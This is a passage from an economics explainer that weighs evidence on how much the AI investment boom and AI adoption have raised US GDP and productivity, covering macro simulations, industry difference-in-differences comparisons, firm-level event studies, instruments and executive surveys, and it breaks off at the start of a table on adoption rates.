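In FRB/US, booms and busts have almost symmetrical effects. If the buildout stopped and the AI stock gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after. Furman questions whether a real bust would be so mild. In the Atlanta Fed paper *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026) project substantial declines in consumption if the S&P 500 fell by 25, 35 or 50 percent.

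Furman describes the simulation as one model and not the definitive truth. Unlike the spending tallies, it follows the boom's knock-on effects through the rest of the economy, which is why the economist Menzie Chinn recommends it in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom's Impact* (2026).

### How the baseline and the import share move the answer

A simple formula reproduces most of Furman's result for the buildout alone:

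domestic boost = (AI-related spending − what it would have been anyway) × (1 − import share)

Total spending on data centers and their equipment is about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Spending equal to 1.3 percent of GDP is above trend, and 75 percent of that is imported, so the boost is 1.3 × 0.25, or about 0.3 percent of GDP. The full model gives the same figure, which suggests that its estimates of the extra spending by newly hired workers and the damage from higher interest rates roughly cancel out.

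The table shows the formula's results under other assumptions. The bottom row is for the case in which cloud computing would have kept expanding quickly without AI, so only 0.8 percent of GDP is extra.

| Spending credited to AI, percent of GDP | No imports | 50% imported | 75% imported | 90% imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (all of it) | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 (above the 2015–2022 trend) | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
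| 0.8 (above a steeper trend) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

An analyst can calculate a boost of 2.5 percent or 0.1 percent of GDP from the same $840 billion. The 92 percent claim belongs in the "no imports" column, with all the growth in spending attributed to AI.

The import share is also open to dispute. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that IT equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and buildings and power the rest. If 90 percent of the equipment and 10 percent of the rest are imported, imports make up 63 percent of the total, and the boost rises from 0.3 to about 0.5 percent of GDP. Furman, however, says that trade data point to an import share above 75 percent. The result also depends on the trend used for comparison. Satyam Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, compared a wider set of categories with its 2011–2022 trend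 and found GDP already about 0.5 percent larger in the second quarter of 2025.

Measuring the data center buildout accurately matters more as it grows. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that it will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the railroad or telecommunications booms.

### Crowding out

The formula leaves out investment that firms would have made if AI had not pushed up their costs. Furman reports that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, construction spending on factories fell 22 percent after adjusting for costs, and spending on offices and warehouses fell 13 percent each. An earlier Barron's article, *AI Investment Shines in a Sluggish Economy* (Levine, 2026), reported that fixed investment outside the AI categories also fell,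 by 10 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, which took a full percentage point off growth.

The drop of 0.7 percent of GDP is more than twice the boost from the buildout. If the AI boom caused just under half of the drop, and the lost investment would have gone to American producers, the boom would have added nothing to domestic spending. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since tariffs or weak demand for offices could explain part of the decline, but no one has yet separated these causes. The simulation allows for crowding out through interest rates, but a model estimated from decades of ordinary data may not fully capture a shortage of memory chips or electricians.

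### Higher output per hour without better technology

A spending boom can temporarily raise measured productivity even if nobody works with better tools, because firms use their existing workers and equipment more intensively. If construction workers and shareholders buy more furniture, and a chair maker meets a 2 percent rise in orders with only 0.5 percent more hours, its output per hour rises about 1.5 percent. The gain disappears if orders fall back, or as the firm hires enough people to return to its old pace of work.

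In Furman's simulation, GDP rises 0.6 percent and the unemployment rate falls 0.3 points, so employment rises roughly 0.3 percent if the labor force stays the same. Output per worker is therefore about 0.3 percent higher, even though the simulation includes no productivity gain from AI. Over two and a quarter years, that is a little over 0.1 points a year. Output per hour would rise less, since people also work longer in a boom. This distortion is minor compared with the acceleration of 0.8 points a year since the 2010s, but it would reverse in a bust and could then make AI's contribution look smaller than it is.

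Prices help distinguish a demand boom from a productivity gain, because better technology lowers costs while extra spending pushes prices up. Carollo and colleagues find that AI-linked price increases, in memory chips and software for example, have been large enough to raise overall inflation. This looks more like a demand boom, although software prices may also have risen because the products now do more.

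### Imported servers in later years

Even if an imported server adds nothing to GDP in the year of purchase, it becomes part of the American capital stock, and its later output counts toward GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of a rack of 72 AI chips at about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, power and cooling. The rack itself accounts for roughly $3 million. At Furman's import shares, about $2.9 million of the total goes abroad, so the purchase adds about $1.6 million to GDP.

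Cloud providers quote rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack, which costs about $0.2 million a year to run. If consumers or foreign customers buy the computing, nearly all of that rent is new GDP. If an American carmaker buys it, the rent is a cost of making cars, and GDP rises only if the carmaker produces more or saves on something else. Either way, a running data center employs few people, so output per hour tends to rise, and growth accounting records much of the increase as capital deepening. The effect on TFP is uncertain and depends on whether output rises by more than the capital stock (St. Louis Fed, 2026).

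Some evidence suggests that this later stage has begun. When Carpinelli and colleagues measured growth by industry instead of by spending, technology contributed 0.5 percentage points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40 percent of growth in the first half of the year. This method counts services from data centers already in operation, but it also includes technology businesses that have little to do with AI.

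These rents probably overstate what a rack will earn over its lifetime. They are advertised prices for racks in constant use, and large customers negotiate discounts. Returns that pay off a rack in under a year should also attract enough new data centers to bring prices down. GDP also doesn't subtract wear and obsolescence. If the $3 million rack lasts three years, $1 million of each year's revenue only replaces equipment, and most of the money for the next rack will again go abroad.

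## Comparing industries by their use of AI

Comparing industries requires much less modeling than simulating the whole economy without AI, because some industries use AI heavily and others hardly use it at all. If AI caused the faster productivity growth, growth should have increased more in the industries that use AI heavily than in the rest.

### A comparison by hand

*AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Human Resources Director, reports a simple comparison by Eric Basmajian, the founder of EPB Research. He grouped information, professional services and finance, usually counted as the heaviest AI users, and compared their growth in output per worker with that of the rest of the private economy.

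| Output per worker, percent a year | 2005–2022 | Since the end of 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heavy-using sectors | 2.2 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Rest of the private economy | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

Growth rose by 2.8 percentage points in the heavy-using sectors and by 0.5 points elsewhere, so the heavy users sped up by 2.3 points more. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Comparing each group with its own past removes permanent differences between the groups, such as software always growing faster than restaurants. Subtracting the change among light users removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as the end of pandemic supply problems.

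The three sectors produce about a quarter of private output, so an extra 2.3 points there would add roughly 0.6 points a year to growth in the private economy. That is large compared with the national acceleration of 0.8 points since the 2010s. But this figure measures AI's effect only if the heavy users would have sped up by just 0.5 points without AI. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and most disputes about industry comparisons are about whether it holds.

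### The regression

With many industries and many years, economists make the same comparison with a regression:

growth(i, t) = industry effect(i) + year effect(t) + β × heavy user(i) × after(t) + error(i, t)

Growth(i, t) is productivity growth in industry i in year t. The industry effect is the industry's usual growth rate, and the year effect is the change in growth shared by all industries that year. "Heavy user" equals 1 for industries that use AI a lot and 0 for the others, and "after" equals 1 once AI has arrived and 0 before. Their product is 1 only for heavy users after AI's arrival, so β is the extra growth of those industries in those years. The error term covers all other influences on growth. With Basmajian's four growth rates, β is 2.3.

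Highfill and Samuels estimated this equation for 61 private industries. They treated 2022 and 2023 as the "after" years and the quarter of sectors that used AI most in 2022 as the heavy users. They found that TFP grew about 2 points a year faster in the heavy-using industries than the equation would otherwise predict. Labor productivity grew about 1 point faster, but this result was less statistically significant.

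Their group averages show where the labor productivity result comes from.

| Labor productivity, percent a year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Other industries | 1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |

Growth barely rose in the industries that use AI heavily. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from a slump in the other industries, which the regression uses to estimate how the heavy users would have done without AI. That is a strong assumption for 2022 and 2023, when reopening and rising interest rates were affecting industries very differently and only about one company in 20 used AI. The TFP result is somewhat better supported, since TFP growth rose from 0.7 to 2.0 percent in the heavy-using industries while it fell elsewhere.

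### Four studies from 2026

| Study | Measure of AI | What it compares | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çakır Melek and Miller | Share of firms using AI | Growth since late 2023, and change in contributions since the 2010s | Heavy users grew faster, but AI use barely explains which industries drove the pickup |
| Syverson, Economic Innovation Group | Share of firms using AI | Change in contributions, 2019–2025 against 2007–2019 | A positive link that could be chance |
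| Tedeschi, Axios | AI adoption by sector | Growth before and after the pandemic | Heavy users grew faster, but they already did before the pandemic |
| Luck, CSIS | Six measures of AI exposure | Changes in hours and productivity growth through 2024 | No link |

In the Kansas City Fed bulletin, Çakır Melek and Miller matched industry productivity data with a Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they use AI. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. The relationship accounted for 19 percent of the variation in productivity growth between industries (an R-squared of 0.19).

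They then asked whether AI use explained which industries had driven the national pickup. They measured how much each industry's contribution, meaning its productivity growth multiplied by its share of the economy, had changed since the 2010s. The R-squared fell to 0.03. On their fitted line, the contribution rose by about 0.08 points for an industry where no firm uses AI and by about 0.12 points for one where 10 percent of firms do. The fitted line implies that most of that second industry's increase would have come without any AI use there.

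The stronger result compares industries' growth rates in a single period, so it is not a difference-in-differences. The weaker result compares industries with their own past, but it also depends on industry size, which probably makes AI look less important than it is to the firms using it. A small industry could double its growth rate with AI and hardly change its contribution to overall growth. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's despite lower AI use, although official figures, which measure manufacturing output differently, show little acceleration in manufacturing.

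The bulletin also found that the pickup was narrow. The weakest contributors, industries making up about 64 percent of the economy, had together added nothing to productivity growth since 2022. This could reflect the early spread of a new technology, or a few industries doing well for unrelated reasons.

Syverson made a similar comparison for the Economic Innovation Group, using the same survey and each sector's share of hours worked. Sectors with more AI use had larger increases in their contributions, but the link was too weak to rule out chance. Much of the weakness came from retail, where productivity growth sped up sharply even though few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation was more than twice as large and much less likely to be due to chance.

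Syverson rightly calls leaving retail out "thin statistical ice". Removing the observation that fits a pattern worst will strengthen the pattern, and a skeptic could just as well remove the information sector. The period is also a problem, because about half of 2019–2025 came before ChatGPT. An AI effect that began in 2023 would be diluted, and any unrelated change during the pandemic would count as part of it.

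### When the heavy users were already ahead

The table shows four made-up industries. AI has had no effect on any of them.

| Industry | Firms using AI, percent | Growth 2010–2014 | Growth 2015–2019 | Growth 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Consulting | 30 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Restaurants | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Construction | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average lead of software and consulting | | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

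An economist who looked only at 2023–2026 might attribute heavy users' entire 4.5-point lead in growth to AI. Difference-in-differences is more accurate because it subtracts their 3.5-point lead from 2015–2019. It still leaves a false AI effect of 1 point, because the lead was already widening by a point each period.

Economists can catch this error with a placebo test, in which they pretend that AI arrived earlier than it did. If they set the arrival date at 2015 in this example, they again find an "AI effect" of 1 point, when there was nothing to cause it. Subtracting this false effect from the later one gives the right answer, zero.

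According to Axios, Tedeschi found that sectors with high AI adoption have faster productivity growth, but that they also did before the pandemic. AI therefore can't account for the whole difference, though it may have widened it.

The information sector, which includes software publishing, telecommunications and data centers, is the clearest case. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), output per worker there grew 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.2 percent in the whole economy, a lead of 11.5 points. But growth in the sector has averaged 7.7 percent a year since 2010, against 1.2 percent for the economy, so a lead of about 6.5 points is normal.

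That leaves about 5 points, which is still a lot. The usual lead may be a little smaller than the long average suggests, because that average includes the recent fast years. The bank says only that early AI-driven gains are possible, which seems right given one year of data on a sector with 1.8 percent of US employment.

### Surplus workers as a rival explanation

In an analysis of national growth for CSIS, Luck attributed most of the pickup to the end of labor hoarding, as firms let go of surplus workers they had kept through the pandemic. The industry data are another test of this explanation.

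Luck first checked six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries cut their hours growth after 2022 or which had faster productivity growth through 2024. Luck then replaced AI exposure with a measure of how far each industry had held on to surplus workers through 2021. This measure did predict the later cuts in hours growth, and the link was statistically significant. When Luck put both kinds of measure in the same regression, only the surplus-worker measure predicted the cuts.

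This is the most informative of the four studies because it tests AI against a specific alternative explanation. The same method did find a link with hoarding, which partly answers the objection that industry data are too noisy to show anything.

But over-retention predicted slower growth in hours, which doesn't show that it predicted productivity growth. Some of the link may also be automatic, because an industry whose hours were unusually high in 2021 for any reason, including a data error, would appear to have over-retained workers that year and would tend to show slower growth in hours afterward.

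Labor hoarding and AI use are also hard to separate in technology firms, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then adopted AI early. The Brookings Institution warns that exposure to AI may be correlated with pandemic over-hiring, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers.

In the information sector, the estimate of AI's contribution depends heavily on why firms cut jobs. Human Resources Director calculates that the sector's output rose 35 percent between the end of 2022 and mid-2026 while its payrolls fell 10 percent. Output per job therefore rose 50 percent, which put it about 19 percent above its earlier trend. If the sector had produced the same output without cutting jobs, output per job would be only about 7 percent above trend, so more than half of the excess comes from the job cuts. That part is due to AI if AI let firms manage with fewer people,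 but not if they were correcting their over-hiring.

Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, leans toward AI as the explanation. In comments reported by Fortune, he accepted that earlier payroll cuts in information and communication technology were probably due to over-hiring, but pointed out that the cuts had continued even as the sector boomed. Over-hiring explains such cuts less well the longer they continue.

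Evidence from abroad weakens the case that AI caused the rise in US productivity. A Financial Times analysis, which Human Resources Director also describes, found that the rise barely appears in Britain, Canada and continental Europe, where firms can buy the same chatbots. The comparison is not decisive, because those firms may use chatbots less and don't include the American companies that sell AI. The analysis also dates the US turning point to 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies had a new reason to cut costs.

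### The missing intercept

Even with better data, comparisons between industries would miss any effect AI had on all of them at once, because the year effect in the regression absorbs changes common to all industries. Economists call the missed part of the effect the missing intercept, after the constant term in a regression.

The next table shows three made-up economies in which heavy users of AI produce a quarter of output.

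| True effect on heavy users, points | True effect on other industries, points | Difference-in-differences estimate | True effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The estimate is 1.0 in every row. Multiplying it by a quarter gives 0.25 points for the economy, which is right in the first row, much too low in the second and much too high in the third.

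All three could happen. Office software with built-in AI might help staff in every industry a little, as in the second row. Or the data center boom could crowd out enough investment at other firms to slow their productivity growth, as in the third. Highfill and Samuels acknowledge that their method measures only the relative effect of being an AI-intensive industry.

In a November note, Morgan Stanley sorted 64 US industries by their exposure to AI, according to Eastmoney's *海外研选日报1109* (2026), a Chinese digest of bank research.

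| Contribution to growth in output per employee, points | Year to Q2 2025 | Year to Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 high-exposure industries | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 52 other industries | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The high-exposure industries pulled sharply ahead of the others, yet total growth did not change. AI's gains may have arrived just as the pandemic recovery faded in the other industries. The AI boom may also have drawn investment and workers away from those industries, or they may have slowed for some unrelated reason. Comparing the two groups gives the same result in each case, but AI's contribution to national growth would be quite different.

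### Measuring which industries use AI

The sectors that use AI most also contain the companies that produce it. When a data center rents out more computing power, productivity rises in the information sector even if its customers become no more productive. Morgan Stanley's economists attribute the recent speedup in high-exposure industries mainly to output connected with AI infrastructure, not to firms across the economy redesigning their work. Stiroh's 2002 study of computers avoided this problem by separating the industries that made computers from those that used them. Highfill and Samuels could not do the same for AI because its main producers also sell many other things.

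Growth may also lead to AI use, because fast-growing industries have money to spend on new tools. Çakır Melek and Miller note this possibility, and it applies equally to Syverson's comparison, which measures AI use in 2025, at the end of the growth that AI use is meant to explain.

Measuring AI use before the growth happened would help. When Highfill and Samuels ranked sectors by their AI use in 2018, the productivity effects kept the same sign but were no longer statistically significant. The five heavy-using sectors in 2018 differ from those in 2022 only by including finance instead of education, and that was enough to change the result. The 2018 survey also mostly covered older tools such as speech recognition and machine vision, so it may not be a good indicator of which sectors benefit from chatbots.

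Luck avoids some of this by using exposure, or how much of an industry's work AI could do. A boom can lead an industry to buy more AI, but it doesn't quickly change the kind of work the industry does. The drawback is that exposed industries don't always use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found in a national survey that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in AI use between occupations. In most of the occupations and tasks where people use AI, fewer than half of the workers use it. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found that AI-exposed industries in Denmark were losing jobs, but traced only about a quarter of the loss to firms that had adopted AI.

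An imprecise measure makes an effect look smaller. If half of the variation in exposure scores is random noise unrelated to AI use, the estimated effect will be about half the true one. This may explain some of the gap between Luck's null result and the positive links in the adoption studies.

Adoption is also a crude measure. Highfill and Samuels count a company that only tested AI as a user, so it has the same weight as one that runs its whole customer service with it. Firms that adopt AI also tend to have adopted other digital technologies. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that across sectors the share of firms using AI has a correlation of 0.92 with cloud computing and 0.90 with specialized software. An economist could add cloud use to the regression as a control, but the high correlation would make the standard error on AI's effect about two and a half times as large. In practice,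 sector data can show whether productivity growth sped up in digital industries, but not whether AI was the reason.

### Twenty sectors are very few

A simplified calculation shows how large an AI effect would have to be before sector data revealed it. Suppose there are 20 sectors, five of which use AI heavily, and that the change in growth varies between sectors with a standard deviation of 2 points for reasons unrelated to AI. The difference between the two groups' averages then has a standard error of

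2 × √(1/5 + 1/15) ≈ 1.0

so AI would have to speed up the heavy users by about 2 points before the difference reached two standard errors.

Suppose AI adds 0.4 points a year to national productivity growth, half of the acceleration since the 2010s, and all of it comes from industries that use AI heavily and produce a quarter of output. Productivity in those industries would grow 1.6 points a year faster than it would without AI. A study of this kind would find a statistically significant effect only about one time in three, so it would probably miss AI's contribution even though AI caused half of the acceleration.

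Splitting sectors into smaller industries helps only if the AI data are equally detailed. Highfill and Samuels have productivity figures for 61 industries but AI figures for only 19 sectors, so all the industries within a sector get the same AI score. They therefore calculate standard errors by treating the data as 19 groups rather than 61 separate cases.

With so few sectors, a single one can also change the result. Whether Syverson's link looks real depends on retail, and whether Highfill and Samuels's does depends on swapping finance for education. A significant result from 20 sectors therefore deserves about as much suspicion as a null one.

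### Why a null result through 2024 does not settle 2026

Luck argues that the CSIS results rule out AI effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024, the last year with published industry detail. Such tests have too little power to rule out a moderate effect, but very large effects do seem unlikely. The results also fit the timing argument against AI as the source of recent productivity growth.

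A comparison of industries that found no effect of AI in 2024 provides much less evidence about the two years since. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), the share of S&P 500 firms that had adopted AI deeply rose from 1 percent in 2022 to 5.7 percent in 2025. If AI's effect on an industry grows with use, an effect too small to find in 2024 could be several times larger by now.

Luck's data also end at about the time the exposed industries began to outpace the rest. *The uncomfortable truth about AI and the American worker* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an April report by Morgan Stanley, which found that the quarter of industries most exposed to AI contributed 1.7 of the 2.4 percentage points of growth in output per employee during 2025, up from 0.7 points a year earlier. The bank's November note likewise dates these industries' speedup from the end of 2024.

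Those figures do not overturn Luck's result, because they do not adjust for earlier trends or over-hiring, and they measure output per employee instead of output per hour. The high-exposure industries also varied. According to Eastmoney, about half of them were losing jobs. Data processing and software were growing fast while cutting staff, the securities industry was expanding output and employment, and computer manufacturers were hiring faster while their output fell. Law firms added staff without producing more.

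Repeating Luck's regressions with data for 2025 and 2026 would be a better test. Over-retention in 2021 should explain less and less of the growth after 2024. If AI has replaced it as the cause, the AI measures should begin to predict which industries' productivity growth sped up, even when the regression includes over-retention.

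## Studies of firms that adopt AI

A country has only a few dozen industries to compare but thousands of firms, and firms in the same industry often differ in whether they use AI. Comparing firms within an industry also removes the effect of anything that influenced them all equally, such as higher interest rates. However, firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do are unusual in other ways.

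### Which firms adopt AI

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They could match the British answers to company accounts. Firms using AI had more employees, paid higher wages and produced more per worker than other firms, and their productivity grew faster in 2025. *Mind the Gap* (Blandin, Deming and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff.

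Suppose a chair maker is better run than its rival and produces 6 percent more per worker with or without AI. It then buys an AI system that raises its output per worker by 1 percent. An economist who compares the two firms finds a gap of about 7 percent, but only about a seventh of it comes from AI. Attributing the whole gap to AI is an error that economists call selection bias.

Selection can also bias the estimate downward. Struggling firms may buy AI to cut costs, and a plain comparison would then understate AI's effect. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger US factories and those with more structured production management were more likely to use AI in 2021, but that earlier productivity did not predict use.

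### Adding controls

The simplest remedy is to compare adopters with non-adopters that resemble them in size, industry, age and so on. A regression does this by including those traits as controls:

output(i) = β × AI use(i) + γ × controls(i) + error(i)

Here β is the difference in output associated with AI use among firms that are alike on every control. Economists who interpret β as AI's effect must assume that these firms don't differ in any other way that affects output.

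*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper by the same team, shows how much controls can matter. The economists worked with the Census Bureau to ask plant managers in 2021 whether they used AI for tasks such as quality control and equipment maintenance, and whether they used specific technologies such as machine vision. They combined the answers into an index of AI use. With few controls, plants that used more AI had significantly higher output, largely because big plants use more AI. Once the economists controlled for size and industry, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. When they also controlled for management practices, plant age and capital, a plant one standard deviation higher on the AI index had 1.33 percent lower TFP.

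Control variables can also remove part of AI's effect. McElheran and her colleagues found that older plants that adopted AI tended to abandon management practices that had worked well, such as tracking production targets, and that this explains about half of those plants' productivity loss. If adopting AI caused the change in management, a regression that holds management constant leaves out that part of the loss.

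### Event studies

Even a long list of controls leaves out traits that nobody records, such as a talented founder. An event study deals with the ones that don't change by comparing each firm with its own past:

outcome(i, t) = firm effect(i) + date effect(t) + Σ β(k) × adopter(i) × [t is k years from adoption] + error(i, t)

The firm and date effects serve the same purpose as the industry and year effects in the industry regression. The sum covers every year before and after adoption except one reference year, usually the year just before adoption. Each β(k) is therefore the adopters' lead over other firms in year k minus their lead in the reference year.

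The coefficients from before adoption matter as much as those from after it. The table shows three made-up cases, with each β(k) in percent.

| What happened | 3 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before | Year of adoption | 1 year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI raised productivity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Adopters were already pulling ahead | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Firms adopted AI after a bad year, then recovered | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

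The last two columns are the same in every row, but AI had no effect in the second and third cases. Here too, economists must assume parallel trends. A flat line before adoption makes that assumption more believable but doesn't prove it, because a firm may buy AI in the same month that it hires a better manager. Firms that adopted AI in 2023 are also a poor benchmark for firms that adopted it in 2025, because AI may still be changing the earlier adopters' productivity.

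Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, applied this method to Danish records. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI could affect strongly, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly data on earnings and hours. They didn't know when each person had started using chatbots, so they used OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the event for everyone.

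Humlum and Vestergaard's event study showed that the whole earnings gap between chatbot users and similar non-users existed before ChatGPT. Compared with similar non-users at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbots, users earned about 9 percent more if their employers encouraged chatbots and about 4 percent more if their employers didn't. Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings and hours. Total hours also hadn't changed differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces.

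The Danish results are precise, but they don't measure productivity, because the available company accounts stopped in 2022. If an accounting office handled more clients with the same staff, hours and pay, its productivity would rise but these results would look the same. The study is still evidence against large labor savings by the end of 2024.

The workplace comparison also has AI users on both sides. At workplaces that neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 41 percent of workers had used one on the job, though only 7 percent did so daily. Any benefit they got from AI would shrink the measured difference between adopters and non-adopters.

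### Instruments for adoption

An event study still fails if adopters were about to speed up for some other reason. Economists can get around this if something nudges certain firms toward AI without affecting their productivity in any other way. They call such a nudge an instrument. Suppose a government subsidizes AI software in half of its regions, chosen by lottery. Adoption reaches 30 percent there and 20 percent elsewhere, and the subsidized regions' firms end up 0.4 percent more productive. The lottery is the only systematic difference between the regions, so the extra adopters must account for the whole 0.4 percent:

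effect of AI = productivity gap ÷ adoption gap = 0.4 ÷ 0.10 = 4 percent

The estimate is an average for the firms that adopted AI because of the subsidy. Firms that would have adopted it anyway may gain more or less.

Dividing by a small adoption gap also magnifies mistakes. If the lottery was unfair and the subsidized regions were already 0.2 percent more productive, the estimate would be too high by 0.2 ÷ 0.10, or 2 percentage points.

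In *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. They used the adoption rate of comparable American firms as an instrument for each European firm's adoption, reasoning that a European firm's own luck or management cannot affect how many American firms adopt AI. They found that adoption raised labor productivity by about 4 percent without reducing employment, and that the gains went mostly to medium-sized and large firms.

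American and European firms of the same kind have more in common than AI, so the instrument may not isolate AI's effect. If worldwide demand for engineering software rose after the pandemic, for example, its makers on both continents would have adopted AI and also grown faster. The estimated effect of AI would then include the effects of that demand. The economists attribute the gain to capital deepening, which suggests that the gain also includes the return on other equipment and software that firms bought alongside AI.

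McElheran and her colleagues used a different instrument for American factories: whether a plant's manager cited a lack of expertise as a barrier to using AI. Plants whose managers didn't cite this barrier used about 8 percent more AI. With this instrument, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use lowered TFP by about 44 percent, compared with the 1.33 percent they found using controls. They don't consider the larger loss typical, since it applies to plants that adopted AI only because they had the expertise.

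Even for those plants, a 44 percent loss is hard to believe. If the 8 percent refers to 0.08 of a standard deviation, the method multiplies the underlying productivity gap by about 12, so that gap would be only about 5 percent. It could arise without AI if, for example, managers of the most productive plants had thought harder about AI and so noticed sooner what their staff lacked.

The evidence that there was an early productivity loss is stronger than the evidence for its size. Plants that used more AI also held more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff, as one would expect if they were rebuilding their production lines. The economists therefore attribute the loss mainly to real disruption, and not just to the unrecorded investment behind the J-curve formula.

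Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent more labor productivity growth from 2017 to 2021. But this result covers only plants that survived, and including those that adopted AI and then closed would lower the average. The plants mostly used machine vision and forecasting software from before ChatGPT. An office that subscribes to a chatbot doesn't have to rebuild an assembly line, so its early losses are probably smaller.

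### Asking executives what AI did

Managers know what else changed at their firms, so economists can ask them to estimate what would have happened without AI. Yotzov and his colleagues asked executives how AI had affected sales per employee over the past three years. 89 percent saw no effect, the finding that The Economist reported. The others reported either a gain or loss of less than 5 percent, which the economists counted as 2.5 percent, or a larger one, which they counted as 7.5 percent. The average gain was 0.29 percent over three years, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. Executives expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years, and American executives expected about 2.3 percent.

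*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports larger estimates, based on a survey of 734 US executives, most of them chief financial officers, near the end of 2025. The survey asked executives how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and the paper estimates the gain in revenue per worker by subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue. Large firms expected AI to raise revenue by 1.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent in 2026, which implies a gain of 2.5 percent. Across all firms, the estimated gain was 0.6 percent in 2025, and the expected gain for 2026 was 1.8 percent.

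When the same executives estimated output per worker directly, they put the 2025 gain at about 1.7 percent in small firms and 2.1 percent in large ones. Baslandze and her colleagues suggest that the extra output hasn't reached revenue yet. The executives may also have been too optimistic, which the researchers list among the limits of their survey.

All of these averages are uncertain because the firms' answers were rough. In the survey of financial executives, the smallest positive answer was a gain of 1 to 5 percent, which the economists counted as 3 percent. If a fifth of firms gave that answer and the rest reported no change, the average gain would be 0.6 percent. If each of those firms had gained only 1 percent, the average would be 0.2 percent.

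Sales per worker can also overstate or understate the gain from AI. If the chair maker pays $10,000 for AI subscriptions and sells an extra $10,000 worth of chairs, its sales per worker rise, but the value it adds after paying suppliers doesn't. This matters because most AI spending by typical firms goes on subscriptions, services and training. Sales per worker can understate the gain if competition forces firms that use AI to pass their savings on through lower prices, because revenue may then barely rise even though real output does.

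The executives' estimates are far below the European result. Yotzov's average includes firms that don't use AI, but even if the 69 percent that do had made the whole gain, their average gain would be only 0.4 percent, a tenth of the European 4 percent. Executives may overlook gains that show up in the accounts, or they may be right and the European figure includes growth that AI didn't cause.

### Why adoption rates range from 17 to 88 percent

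To turn any of these effects into a national figure, economists need to know how much of the economy has adopted AI. The official source is the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20 to 23 percent expected to use it within six months.

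Census Bureau survey results on AI use are hard to compare over time because the question changed. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A furniture shop that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no before and yes afterward, so part of any rise across that date comes from the new wording. Before the change, the reported rate of AI use had grown 68 percent in a year, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

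The Census Bureau also asked more detailed questions about AI from November 17, 2025 to February 8, 2026 (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the answers to study how AI spreads within firms. Other surveys give much higher adoption rates. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr contrasts the Census figure with a survey of mostly large firms by the consulting company McKinsey.

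| Source | What it measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
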